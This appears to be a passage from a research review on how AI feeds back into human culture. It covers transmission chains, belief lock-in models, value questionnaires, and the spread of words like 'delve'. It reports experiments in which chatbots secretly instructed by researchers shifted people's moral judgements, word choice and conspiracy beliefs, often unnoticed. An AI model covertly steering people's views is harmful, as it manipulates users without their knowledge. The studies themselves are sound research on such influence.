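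The equations also assume that training reproduces the writers' average exactly, which the neural network in the face experiment and the models in the collapse experiment did not do. If each retrained AI in the original example hedged a quarter less than the text it learned from, the AI would settle at 24 per cent and the writers at an average of 32, instead of 40. The writers' fixed preferences stop the decline there. If their preferences moved toward whatever they had been writing, hedging would keep falling until none was left.

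Whether AI causes slow drift may therefore depend on whether it changes people's preferences or only what they produce while using it. Thejaswi and colleagues did not estimate either effect from real writers, and they note that their simulations are not forecasts.

### Can a loop lock in a false belief?

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, propose that the loop will eventually lead a population to settle on false beliefs that new evidence can hardly change. In their mathematical model, people estimate an unknown number from their own noisy measurements. The AI learns from everybody's estimates, and each person then takes the AI's estimate into account. Everyone weights estimates by how confident the source is:

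person's confidence = confidence from own evidence + λ₂ × AI's confidence

AI's confidence = confidence from own evidence + λ₁ × sum of all people's confidence

λ₁ now measures the AI's trust in each person, and λ₂ measures each person's trust in the AI. People treat the AI as an independent source, although its estimate already includes theirs, so they count their own evidence again each time it comes back to them.

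With N − 1 people and one AI, each trip around the loop multiplies this borrowed confidence by (N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂. If there are 100 people and both λs are 0.11, the product is 1.21. After 50 trips, the borrowed confidence has grown almost 14,000-fold, while people's own evidence has grown only in proportion to the number of measurements. New measurements then have almost no effect, and the estimates stay close to where the early measurements put them. If both λs are 0.05, the product is 0.25, so the borrowed confidence fades and the estimates approach the truth.

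The proof shows only that the final estimate will not be exactly right. An estimate that draws on early evidence from 100 people could still be very close. The model also assumes that people never realise the AI has learned from them, and that their trust does not fall when its answers conflict with what they observe. The model does not apply directly to values, because there is no true number to measure.

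The researchers then simulated the loop with 100 copies of GPT-4.1 Nano playing people with opinions from a Reddit debate forum. Another copy played an authority that summarised all their opinions and reported back to them. On each of four topics, the group converged near one end of an opinion scale from 0 to 1. On one topic, the average moved from about 0.5 to about 0.9. An authority that reported the average faithfully would have kept the group near 0.5, so the model's own attractor may explain this result better than the loop does. Researchers could test this by running the same simulation with an authority that never sees the group's opinions.

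Qiu and colleagues analysed about 838,000 conversations from a website that gave people access to ChatGPT models for a year. They measured the diversity of the moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages. Diversity fell over time in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5. The trend turned downward each of the three times the site switched to a newer version of a model. They also compared the messages that each of the heaviest users sent before and after the switches. Diversity fell on all six measures, but only two of the declines were statistically significant.

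This is weak evidence for the loop. A new version differs from the old one in many ways, so a change in users' messages does not show that training on earlier users caused the change. The site's users, or the tasks they used it for, may also have changed. The researchers acknowledge that they do not know why diversity declined after the switches. The messages also show only which subjects people raised, not what they believed about them.

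### Running the whole loop

None of these studies trained a model on people's writing, showed its output to new people and then retrained it on what those people wrote. Researchers could do this with a small language model and short retellings. They would retrain the model on each generation's texts in one arm and train it only on the first generation's texts in the other. The difference between the arms would be the effect of continued learning from people.

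Such an experiment would need many participants, because all the chains that share a retrained model influence one another. Twenty chains with one model would count as a single loop, so each population would need a separate copy of the model. With ten loops per arm, five generations per loop and 20 people per generation, two arms would take 2,000 people. To test whether the loop still narrows what people write when models keep learning from older texts, the researchers would need more arms, with different amounts of the original human text in the training data.

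## Measuring beliefs and values rather than retellings

Most chain experiments with AI score only what people write. Someone who leaves the chemist's doubt out of the playground story may have forgotten it, found it unconvincing or wanted a shorter story, so the retelling is only indirect evidence of what they believe or value.

A chain can record four different things about each participant.

| What a chain can record | How researchers measure it | Example from the playground story |
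|---|---|---|
| What a person repeats | Compare the text they received with the one they wrote | Their retelling drops the chemist's doubt |
| What they believe | Ask how likely a claim is, before and after | They think the coating probably releases lead |
| What they value | Ask how important different goals are to them | They put children's safety ahead of cost |
| What they choose to pass on | Let them decide what to write, or whether to write at all | They warn other parents, or tell nobody |

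People's retellings, beliefs and values can change independently. A careful reteller may keep the chemist's doubt and still be convinced that the coating is dangerous. Two people may agree about the lead but disagree about whether the council should buy new equipment, because they weigh safety and cost differently. Someone may also change their mind without telling anyone.

### What a values questionnaire measures

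The psychologist Shalom Schwartz defines values as broad goals that guide people's choices across many situations. Most people care about both their own success and the welfare of others, for example, so they differ mainly in which they put first when the two conflict. Schwartz's theory arranges 19 values in a circle so that compatible values are next to each other and conflicting ones are opposite. The values form four groups, with openness to change (such as independence) opposite conservation (such as security and tradition), and self-enhancement (such as achievement and power) opposite self-transcendence (such as helping others).

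Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, used a questionnaire based on this theory to study the effect of chatbots on values. It contains 57 short portraits of people with different goals, and respondents rate how much each person is like them, from 1 to 6. Some respondents give high ratings to everything, so researchers subtract each person's own average:

priority = average rating for one group of values − average rating for all values

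Suppose one person's average is 5 for all values and 5.5 for self-enhancement, while another's averages are 3 and 3.5. Both have a priority score of 0.5 for self-enhancement, although the first person's averages are both 2 points higher.

Under this scoring, the priority scores have to balance out, so a rise in one group lowers the others even if the person's ratings of them have not changed. Researchers should therefore report the original ratings as well.

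A person's general ranking of values usually changes over years, but the values that come to mind during a decision depend on the situation. A questionnaire completed right after a conversation may mainly measure these situational values.

### A chain that measured judgements

Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015) had already measured both messages and judgements in human chains in *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*. They ran 15 chains of about ten people on the risks of triclosan, a controversial antibacterial agent. The first person in each chain read six media articles with different views of triclosan, then discussed it freely with the second person, who discussed it with the third, and so on. Everyone marked how dangerous they thought triclosan was on a line from "not dangerous at all" to "extremely dangerous".

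Much of the content disappeared. In one chain, only three of the 30 pieces of information the first person mentioned reached the end, all distorted. The chains also came to focus on different subjects, such as breastfeeding in one and Greenpeace protests in another. But their tone shifted in the same direction, towards the negative. According to the fitted curves, the number of negative statements fell to about 24 per cent of its initial level by the tenth person, and the number of positive ones to about 11 per cent. People who considered triclosan more dangerous also tended to pass on relatively more of the negative statements, although the correlation was only 0.25.

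Moussaïd and colleagues conclude that the tone of a message changes the listener's judgement, which then affects the tone of the next message. Their evidence for the first step is a correlation of 0.55 between how far a person's judgement moved and how far the message they heard was from their earlier judgement. This is weak evidence, because both differences subtract the same earlier judgement. If the message and the two judgements were unrelated but varied equally, the correlation would still be 0.5. The earlier judgement was also indirect. Almost nobody had heard of triclosan, so the researchers had asked about chemicals in food and cosmetics in general.

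A follow-up solved both problems. Jagiello and Hills (2018), in *Bad News Has Wings*, ran 14 chains with a total of 154 people, half about nuclear energy and half about food additives. Each person rated the risk before reading a message and again after writing their own, and the analysis controlled for the first rating. When the share of negative statements a person received was 10 percentage points higher, their second rating was about 4.5 points higher on a 100-point scale, and their own message was about 6 points more negative. People who already knew more about the topic changed their judgement less. The analysis treated members of the same chain as independent, so these estimates are less precise than the reported errors suggest.

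Messages about nuclear energy were more negative on average than those about food additives (74 per cent compared with 65), and only the nuclear messages became significantly more negative along the chain. But perceived risk rose by similar amounts for both topics, 13 points on average. A researcher who had scored only the messages would probably have expected a larger change in opinion about nuclear energy.

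### A push that seemed to last two weeks

Research on AI has mostly studied a single step, from a chatbot to one person. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate how immoral eight actions were, from 1 to 9. One action was a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. After each rating, participants talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the action again. In half of the conversations, the chatbot had secret instructions to change their rating. In the other half, it discussed an unrelated subject, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs. Forty-seven participants rated the same actions again about two weeks later.

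| What the chatbot did | Average rating before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushed for a stricter judgement (26 people) | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Pushed for a more lenient judgement (47 people) | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Discussed something else (47 people) | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.4 |

Participants found the persuasive conversations about as convincing and likeable as the others, so they may not have noticed the attempt to influence them.

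The chatbot always pushed toward the middle of the scale, arguing for leniency when a rating was above 5 and for strictness when it was below 5. This is a problem because extreme ratings tend to move toward the middle when people rate again, even without persuasion (regression to the mean). The average for the unrelated conversations hides this effect because high ratings that fall and low ratings that rise cancel out.

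Teng and colleagues therefore split those ratings into high and low ones. In the first five minutes, neither group changed significantly, but the ratings the chatbot had tried to change did, so the immediate effect seems real. Over the next two weeks, the high ratings fell significantly without any persuasion, while the ratings the chatbot had already lowered stayed about the same. The researchers take this as evidence that the persuasion lasted, but it also means that the difference between the two conditions shrank. Their checks compare the first rating with the second and the second with the third, but not the first with the third, so they do not show how much of the chatbot's effect remained after two weeks.

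The experiment also measured something narrower than values in Schwartz's sense. Someone can become more forgiving of one manager without caring less about fairness. Even a closely related judgement, how much the wrongdoer deserved to be punished, did not change consistently.

### A nudge that faded within minutes

Rahman and colleagues measured general priorities and used chatbots that had no instructions to persuade. In each of three successive tasks, 200 American adults read about somebody's dilemma, wrote advice and completed a third of the values questionnaire. Every dilemma set personal interests against social ones. In one, a person had to choose between a better job in another city and staying with a partner who liked their current city.

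Only the second task involved AI. One group of 50 people read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations in the dilemma. The other three groups discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The researchers had told the models to help people think but not to recommend a decision or promote any values.

The main outcome was the average rating of openness to change and self-enhancement minus the average rating of conservation and self-transcendence. Compared with the group that only read, people who had talked to a chatbot moved toward openness to change and self-enhancement by 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. All three chatbots had similar effects. Self-enhancement accounted for most of the change. The priority score for self-transcendence fell, but its raw ratings hardly did, so participants had not come to care much less about other people.

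By the end of the third task, roughly six minutes later, the difference between the groups had almost disappeared. About a third of this narrowing came from a rise in the group that had only read, and the rest from a fall in the groups that had talked to a chatbot.

Both conditions involved AI text, so the experiment measures what a conversation adds to reading. The conversations also added nearly four minutes to the task, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the chatbot's replies from the effect of thinking and typing for longer. Adding a group that discussed the dilemma with another person, or wrote notes alone for the same time, would help separate the two.

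### Why the two results differ

The experiments used chatbots for different purposes. Teng and colleagues' chatbot gave people reasons to judge one action differently, which they could remember later. Rahman and colleagues' chatbots mainly seem to have briefly made personal goals more prominent. Value priorities can change for longer when somebody deliberately tries to change them. Rahman and colleagues cite a 30-minute exercise that encouraged people to care more about helping others and had effects that were still detectable four weeks later.

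The follow-up measures also differ. Teng and colleagues asked about the same eight actions each time, so participants may have remembered their previous answers. Rahman and colleagues used different questionnaire items after a new dilemma, which may have brought other values to mind. Their result therefore does not show that the shift would have faded in six minutes if participants had simply waited.

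Researchers could find out which differences matter by assigning people to a persuasive or a neutral chatbot and later asking them about both the case they discussed and a new one. As in the removal test for beliefs, a change in answers about the new case would suggest that the chatbot had influenced more than their judgement of the original case, perhaps something closer to a value.

### Beliefs that people do not pass on

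A changed belief can spread through a population only if people act on it or talk about it. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people would share what a chatbot had persuaded them of. Each participant chose a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a chatbot that argued either for or against it. In the last of four experiments, 1,272 Americans also wrote an imagined social media post about the theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they would be to share it.

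Three of the four models changed beliefs substantially in both directions. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, raised belief by 23 points on a 100-point scale when it argued for a theory and lowered it by 17 when it argued against one. The fourth, GPT-5.2, mostly either refused to promote the theories or argued against them.

Chatbots changed what participants would post much more when they argued against a theory than when they argued for one. After chatbots argued against a theory, the proportion of participants who would probably share a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points, and the proportion who would post against it rose by 22. When chatbots argued for a theory, the proportion who would post in its favour rose by about 9 points with Claude and Grok 4 and by 4 with Gemini 3 Pro, but none of these increases was statistically significant. Among conversations in which the model followed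 its instructions, arguing against a theory changed posts about three times as much as arguing for one. With all conversations included, it changed them 28 times as much, largely because GPT-5.2 had refused to promote the theories.

Changes in belief do not explain this difference, since belief had moved by similar amounts in both directions. Even among people whose belief had not moved in the direction the chatbot argued for, arguments against a theory had a larger effect on posts than arguments for it. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they say in public, because sharing something false can damage their reputation.

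An experiment that scored only the posts would therefore miss much of a chatbot's effect on belief in conspiracy theories. An ordinary transmission chain could instead create spread that wouldn't otherwise happen, because it requires everyone to write about the theory, including people who would have stayed silent if given the choice.

The posts were imaginary, and no other participants read them. People may also be more willing to mention a conspiracy theory to a friend than to post about it publicly. The experiment does not show how long the changes in belief would have lasted, because the researchers corrected the chatbots' false claims immediately, as they were ethically obliged to do. After the correction, people who had heard arguments for a theory believed it less than they had at the start.

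### What a values chain would need

Moussaïd and colleagues followed judgements along a chain without involving AI. The experiments by Teng, Rahman and Costello used AI but didn't pass what participants wrote on to anyone else. A values chain would combine these designs. Some people would talk to an AI, and researchers would then measure the values of others who had only read those people's messages.

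The topic could be one of Rahman and colleagues' dilemmas. In one arm, the first person in each chain discusses the dilemma with a neutral chatbot. In a second, the first person discusses it with a human adviser who has the same instructions and the same amount of time. In a third, the first person thinks about it alone. In every arm, each participant then writes to the next person in the chain, and all later participants are people with no chatbot or adviser.

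The questionnaire has to measure how each person changed between the start and end of their link in the chain, without letting them simply repeat earlier answers. Rahman and colleagues divided its 57 portraits into three sets of 19, and in a test with 100 people, scores from each set closely matched those from the whole questionnaire. Asking people about their values can change those values, so some chains should skip the first questionnaire. People may also persuade themselves by writing, so half of the participants could answer the second questionnaire before writing their message and the other half afterwards.

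Participants should be able to write about any part of the dilemma, write about something else or send nothing. In a linear chain, one person who sent nothing would end the experiment. Small groups avoid this because newcomers can read messages from whichever members of the previous generation chose to write, so researchers can treat silence as a result instead of missing data.

In a follow-up two weeks later, participants would complete the third set of portraits and give advice on a new dilemma. The researchers would compare each participant with people in the other arms who had started with similar scores, to allow for regression to the mean. The delay is easier to justify ethically with a neutral chatbot than with one that lies, because there are no deliberate falsehoods to correct.

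Teng and colleagues suggest that an AI's influence may last longer than other people's, because an earlier study found that conformity to human opinions lasted no more than three days. But that study used a different task, so the comparison is weak. An experiment would need both human and AI advisers to show whether AI has an unusual effect or whether any ten-minute conversation would do the same.

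The experiment would need to be large. If a chatbot shifts the first person's priorities by 0.4 standard deviations, detecting that shift would take 98 chains per arm, according to the formula for comparing two arms. If only a quarter of the shift reaches the second person, detecting it there would take about 1,570. Adjusting for people's earlier scores could roughly halve this number if those scores had a correlation of 0.7 with the later ones. It would therefore make sense to test two or three links first, and to add more only if an effect reaches the second person.

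Even a short chain could provide numbers that researchers currently have to assume. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model a population in which everyone has an AI assistant that gradually learns their values. At each step, the assistant pulls the person's values toward its own, slightly outdated picture of them:

change in values due to AI = α × (assistant's picture − person's current values)

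A large α can hold people to old values when their circumstances change. The researchers tried different values of α but did not estimate it from people's behaviour. A values chain could at least show whether a single conversation has any lasting effect, but not what years of repeated use would do.

### Why simulated people cannot take their place

Researchers could run a values chain much more cheaply with personas, which are language models instructed to behave like particular people. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (Atif, Saha and Choudhury, 2026) tested whether personas keep the values researchers give them. It based about 1,200 personas on respondents to the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and attitudes. Each persona had a position on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from survival (a focus on security) to self-expression.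 The personas discussed subjects such as the retirement age in almost 3,900 conversations, and another language model judged which values they expressed.

Most of the personas did not clearly express their assigned values even in their first two conversations. By the stricter of two standards, 44 per cent clearly expressed them with GPT-4o, 45 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 32 per cent with Gemma 4 E4B. These percentages are approximate because they depend on the judging model.

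Only 2 to 6 per cent of the personas changed their values in later conversations, by the same standard. A persona that expresses the wrong values from the start and keeps them also counts as stable, so this low rate does not necessarily reflect the stability of human values. The population ended up far from the survey's distribution. People with traditional and survival values made up 10 per cent of the original sample, but 18 per cent of the personas ended up in that group with GPT-4o and 39 per cent with Gemma. The share with moderate positions on both scales fell from 20 per cent to 13 per cent with GPT-4o and 7 per cent with Gemma.

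Personas instructed to be persuasive were especially likely to express the wrong values, with odds three to five times as high as for the comparison group. This is a serious problem for research on influence, because the personas meant to change others' minds often don't argue from their assigned values. Removing details such as age, religion and occupation helped, and in a smaller test with 82 of these simplified personas, GPT-4o expressed the assigned values 71 per cent of the time. But without those details, the personas no longer represented particular kinds of people.

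More accurate personas would still not show how long an influence lasts in people. A program summarised each conversation, including the estimated effect on the persona's values, and added the summary to the instructions for the next one. The persona's memory of an argument therefore depended on what the program recorded. A delayed follow-up would measure retention in people, but with these personas it would mostly test the researchers' choices about memory.

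## From laboratory generations to years of social change

Even if a chain measured people's values directly, its results would be in generations, which have no fixed length. In Caldwell and Millen's experiment, a new builder joined every two and a half minutes. A rumour may pass through ten people in a day, while ten generations of parents and children take about 250 years. To convert a chain's result into years, researchers need to know how often people pass on that kind of material outside the laboratory.

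In the two-state example, an AI's effect halves about every three generations after the AI leaves. If people retell the text once a week, halving takes about three weeks. If each generation is a new year of students who learn from the year above, it takes about three years. *Bridging theory and data* (Deffner et al., 2024) criticises a similar mismatch in research on how skills build up. The theories cover very long periods and populations of very different sizes, while the experiments presented as tests of them follow small groups over a few rounds.

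### How repeated contacts combine

In most transmission chains, each person sees an AI's output only once. Outside the laboratory, the same person may use a chatbot every day for years. If an experiment finds that one contact moves an attitude by 0.3 standard deviations toward the AI's position, the effect of 50 contacts depends on how the shifts combine.

| How shifts combine | Shift after n contacts | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 50 |
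|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| They simply add | 0.3 × n | 0.30 | 0.60 | 1.50 | 3.00 | 15.00 |
| Half of the total fades before the next contact | 0.6 × (1 − 0.5ⁿ) | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Each contact closes 30% of the distance to the AI's position | 1 − 0.7ⁿ | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.83 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

Simply adding the shifts together would move everybody by 15 standard deviations after 50 contacts, which is absurd. If attitudes follow a bell curve, only about one person in 3.5 million is more than 5 standard deviations above the average. With fading, the attitude peaks 0.6 standard deviations from its starting point, because half of that fades before the next contact, which restores it. In the last row, the AI's position is 1 standard deviation from where the person started, and 50 contacts close almost the whole distance. If shifts both fade and depend on the remaining distance,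 the attitude peaks at 0.46.

An experiment with one contact per person cannot distinguish these possibilities, because they all begin with a shift of 0.3. Adding links doesn't help if every link is a new person. A second contact with the same person would help only a little, because distinguishing the predicted shifts of 0.45 and 0.51 would take about 4,400 people per arm, by the formula for comparing two arms. After five contacts, the two predictions differ by 0.25, and about 250 people per arm would be enough.

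Researchers could detect fading more directly by measuring the attitude again just before the second contact. They could also compare people with different starting positions. If each contact closes 30 per cent of the distance, somebody who starts 2 standard deviations away from the AI's position should move by 0.6, and somebody who already agrees with the AI should not move at all. If the effect is instead the same size for everyone, both should move by 0.3. Each starting position would need its own comparison group without AI, to allow for regression to the mean.

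Fading also makes the result depend on how often people use the AI. Suppose each contact shifts an attitude by 0.3 and half of any shift fades every week. The total shift then peaks at 0.32 with one contact every four weeks, 0.6 with one a week and 3.2 with one a day. Researchers don't yet have a reliable fading rate for this calculation, since one chatbot's effect on moral judgements seemed to last two weeks and another's effect on value priorities had almost disappeared after six minutes.

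### Hearing a story from several people

A person in a linear chain hears from one other person, while most people outside the laboratory can compare several accounts. Neu, Garcia-Bernardo and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of this difference in *Social Transmission along Multiple Pathways Promotes Information Fidelity and Reduces Divisiveness*. Participants retold a long scientific article from memory over six generations, each learning from either one or three people in the previous generation. The networks with three sources per person lost less information, and people in separate networks agreed more about what the article said.

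Neu and colleagues collected the data on Mechanical Turk between July and November 2024. Xu and Malkin tested the platform a year later and found that AI use was very common, so chatbots may have written some of these supposedly human retellings too. That alone would not explain the difference between the conditions, unless participants used chatbots more in one than in the other.

The benefit seems to come from having different sources, not only from repetition. Derex and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who learned once from each of two demonstrators passed on more than people who learned twice from the same one. *It happened to a friend of a friend*, a study of how people report the source of a rumour, reports a similar result from a simple model. A claim that the rumour came from a credible friend of a friend could not spread along a linear chain, but could persist when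 each person heard the rumour from three people.

Suppose that a person who knows about the chemist's doubt in the playground story mentions it to any given listener 40 per cent of the time. In a linear chain, the doubt survives ten links about once in 10,000 chains. If everybody instead hears the story from three people and needs only one of them to mention the doubt, the share of people who know about it settles at 44 per cent. Now replace one of each person's three sources with an AI that always leaves the doubt out. The doubt dies out, because the two remaining sources are too few to sustain it. A long linear chain would miss this effect of the AI, because the doubt would disappear with or without it.

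Having several sources protects information only if they are at least partly independent. Three friends who all read the same chatbot's summary may leave out the same details. More contact can also worsen a bias that people share. In *Resampling reduces bias amplification in experimental social networks*, Hardy, Thompson and colleagues gave people a simple decision task with a motive to prefer one answer. Participants made biased decisions more often when they were in a social network.

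### Majorities, institutions and identity

People also choose whom to copy, and many follow the majority. In *Weak content preferences stabilize culture*, Acerbi and de Courson modelled a population in which everyone looks at three others and adopts the version most of them hold. Everyone also has a small probability of switching to version A, whatever the others do. An AI that nudged all its users toward the same version would have a similar effect.

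If the probability of switching is 5 per cent per step, the equations imply that A takes over when more than about 44 per cent of people hold it at the start. Otherwise it settles at about 6 per cent. Once the probability passes 12.5 per cent, A takes over from any starting point. A slowly growing influence might therefore have little visible effect for years and then cause a sudden change. In a variant of the model, people preferred to copy certain prestigious individuals. This preference did not favour either version by itself, but it helped A take over faster.

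The model assumes that the preference for A never changes. That may be reasonable for a human bias, such as a better memory for threats, but less so for the bias of an AI that a company keeps updating.

Institutions can also preserve a tradition against a bias that everyone shares, by rewarding people who follow the tradition or punishing those who don't. *Norm reinforcement, not conformity or environmental factors* gives the example of the Old Order Amish, who live close to people with phones and electricity but avoid both. Strangers who each retell a story once in a transmission chain have no comparable way to enforce a norm.

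People may also avoid something because they associate it with AI. Mezeklieva asked participants to do this, but some people seem to do it unprompted. The best evidence for this is the history of a few English words.

### Checking chains against history

Researchers have compared human chains with the historical record mainly by checking whether both favour the same forms. In *Universal cognitive mechanisms explain the cultural success of bloodletting*, Miton, Claidière and Mercier studied why bloodletting was common in the West for centuries. It might have spread because it worked, because famous physicians recommended it or because people find the idea intuitive. Miton and colleagues searched a database of anthropological reports and found bloodletting in many unrelated cultures. These cultures used it in different ways and for different illnesses, and Western physicians could not have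 persuaded all of them to adopt it.

In transmission chains run in the United States, stories about bloodletting survived longer than stories about some other common treatments. The variants that did best in the laboratory were also the most successful worldwide.

Colour words provide a second case. Xu, Dowman and Griffiths (2013), in *Cultural transmission results in convergence towards colour term universals*, showed people examples from invented systems of colour words and asked them to name other colours. As people passed the systems on, the systems came to resemble those common in real languages. Saral, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive appeal promotes the persistence of inefficient solutions*, tested the proposed cause of bloodletting's success more directly by changing the appearance of a problem-solving task to make some solutions seem more intuitive. They found that useless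 and costly solutions could develop and persist because of their appeal.

These studies are good evidence that chains can reveal which forms people favour, but weaker evidence that chains can predict anything, since the researchers already knew the historical outcome. They also don't establish how many years a laboratory generation represents. For example, a chain could not have shown when doctors would abandon bloodletting.

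Scientific citations may be more useful for timing, because every paper has a date. MIDAS's *Citation Fidelity*, a University of Michigan summary of a talk by the doctoral student Hong Chen, describes how later papers drop a finding's hedges or turn a result about one group into a universal claim. Chen's project measures such changes across millions of papers. With a large enough archive, researchers could estimate how many years each link in a citation chain takes, and whether the changes sped up after scientists started using chatbots.

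### The rise and fall of "delve"

Early versions of ChatGPT used certain words, such as "delve", much more often than people did. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, looked for these words in speech. An article that uses them often may have been written by ChatGPT, but people in an unscripted conversation have to choose their own words.

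The revised study covers 824,634 podcast episodes up to April 2026. The researchers estimated how often people would have said "delve" without ChatGPT by combining data on other words whose use had followed a similar trend before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They excluded words that ChatGPT uses disproportionately often. The table shows how far the share of episodes containing "delve" was above or below this estimate.

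| Podcasts | 13 to 18 months after release | Last six months of data |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% | −15% |
| Education | +32% | −11% |
| Business | +31% | −30% |
| General sample | +9% | −35% |

The early rise was clearest in science and technology podcasts. The rise in education podcasts could be due to chance, the one in the general sample was weak, and sports podcasts showed a slight fall. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 also became more common in science and technology podcasts, 13 of them clearly so. When Yakura and colleagues repeated the analysis with 28 earlier dates in place of ChatGPT's release, they found no such rise on average.

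An experiment with 496 people showed that a chatbot can cause this kind of change. Participants played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that had been secretly instructed to use one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, they described new pictures aloud, without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58 per cent of the time and the alternative 23 per cent. Only 15 people had noticed anything unusual about its vocabulary. The experiment covered a single session, so it cannot show how the effects of many conversations combine.

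The later decline of "delve" resembles a removal test, because newer GPT models largely stopped using the word. But "delve" fell below its earlier level, and it should only have returned to that level if ChatGPT's influence had simply faded. Yakura and colleagues suggest that people began to avoid the word after the media identified it as a sign of AI writing. The newer models may also have contributed, since they use it less than people do. Other words, including "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", remained more common than expected.

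### What written archives add

Written archives show a similar split. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 14,262 papers published since 1982 at CHI, the largest conference on human-computer interaction. "Delve" appeared 0.07 times per 10,000 words in 2022, 0.64 times in 2024 and 0.06 times in 2026. "Underscore" rose from 0.12 to 0.83 and then to 1.23 over the same years. Both words also rose sharply in papers that never mentioned language models, so the increase did not come only from authors quoting chatbots.

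The rise of "underscore" extends beyond one conference. According to *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* (2026), the share of articles from the publisher MDPI that used the word or its variants grew from 0.8 per cent in 2021 to 22.8 per cent in 2025. But in the podcasts that Yakura and colleagues studied, "underscore" became less common than expected. Its formality may explain part of the difference, but the contrast also suggests that much of the increase in writing comes from text that AI wrote or edited.

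A decline in a word's use is just as hard to interpret. *LLM Detection as an Intervention* (2026) found that many more stylistic words rose and then fell in research abstracts between 2022 and 2025 than in any of eight earlier three-year periods, while words related to a paper's topic changed much less. One possible reason is that authors tried to avoid detection by removing words that reveal AI use. They may still rely on AI as much as before.

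The CHI papers also illustrate how easily people can miss slow drift. Kosch and colleagues compared how often papers used very common words, such as "of" and "this". The change from 2022 to 2023 was the smallest between any two consecutive conferences, but the change from 2016 to 2026 was the largest over any ten-year period in the conference's history, because many small steps in roughly the same direction had added up.

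AI may not have caused most of that change. Words started getting longer around 2021 or 2022, before ChatGPT was available to authors. The conference also replaced its page limit with a word limit in 2021, nearly tripled in size, attracted new authors and shifted toward research on AI. Kosch and colleagues conclude that AI accelerated an existing trend, but they cannot separate its effect from these other changes. They also found that vocabulary became more varied, which would be unexpected if AI were making everyone write alike.

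### From words to beliefs

Even for single words, researchers disagree about the cause. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025), another study of unscripted speech, found that most AI-associated words had become moderately more common but that the rise of "delve" was not statistically significant. It suggests that AI may amplify changes already under way. To establish the cause, researchers would have to follow the same speakers for a long time and record how they use AI, how much AI-written language they encounter and how their vocabulary changes.

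Beliefs and values are harder to study in this way. People can start saying "meticulous" without changing their opinions, and podcasts do not record what speakers privately think. Kosch and colleagues cite an experiment in which 1,506 people wrote with an AI assistant that favoured one side of a debate. The assistant changed both what they wrote and the opinions they reported afterwards. The experiment covered only one writing session, so it does not show what years of use would do.

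A panel study, which questions the same people repeatedly, could measure longer effects. Researchers could offer a randomly chosen half of the panel free access to a chatbot and, with everyone's consent, record how both halves use AI. Comparing heavy and light users would not be enough, because the two groups may already have been changing in different ways. If the offer shifted a belief by 0.1 standard deviations over a year, detecting it would take about 1,570 people per arm. If only half as many people took up the offer, the average shift would be 0.05 and the study would need about 6,300 per arm. The experiment would still miss influence that reached the comparison group through friends or the media.

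### Combining the methods

Supporters of chain experiments can reply that a chain is meant to isolate one influence, as Derex and colleagues argue, and not to forecast social change. This is a good defence of a claim such as "this model tends to drop caveats, and people do not restore them", but it does not justify concluding from ten retellings that AI will make a whole society more confident or more uniform.

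Simulations can extend a chain's results to longer periods. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) simulated people who learn a skill from the best performer around them. In one population, people let AI do most of the work, which halved both their average learning error and the variation between them. In another, they used it only for advice, which reduced error by 20 per cent and variation by 5 per cent. The first population did better initially, but the second overtook it after 18 generations because its greater variation produced more exceptional performers. A ten-generation experiment would have missed this reversal. But simulations depend on the numbers researchers assume, and different percentages could change this result.

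Surveys that compare people born at different times provide another kind of evidence. As *How can you capture cultural dynamics?* explains, they can show that a generation shares certain attitudes, but not how one person passed them to another. Chains have the opposite strength, so the methods could work together:

1. A chain experiment estimates how much one contact with an AI changes a person, and how much of that change reaches the next person.
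2. A panel study measures how often people use the AI, how quickly its effects fade and whom else they learn from.
3. A simulation combines these numbers to predict how beliefs should change each year, with a separate prediction for each way that shifts might combine.
4. The researchers compare the predictions with surveys and text archives that they did not use to build the simulation.

The predictions need to be specific, because many things could make a population more confident in its opinions over five years. Researchers would have a stronger test if they predicted which opinions should change, among which users, and how soon after a company releases a model with different tendencies. They should preregister these predictions before the release.
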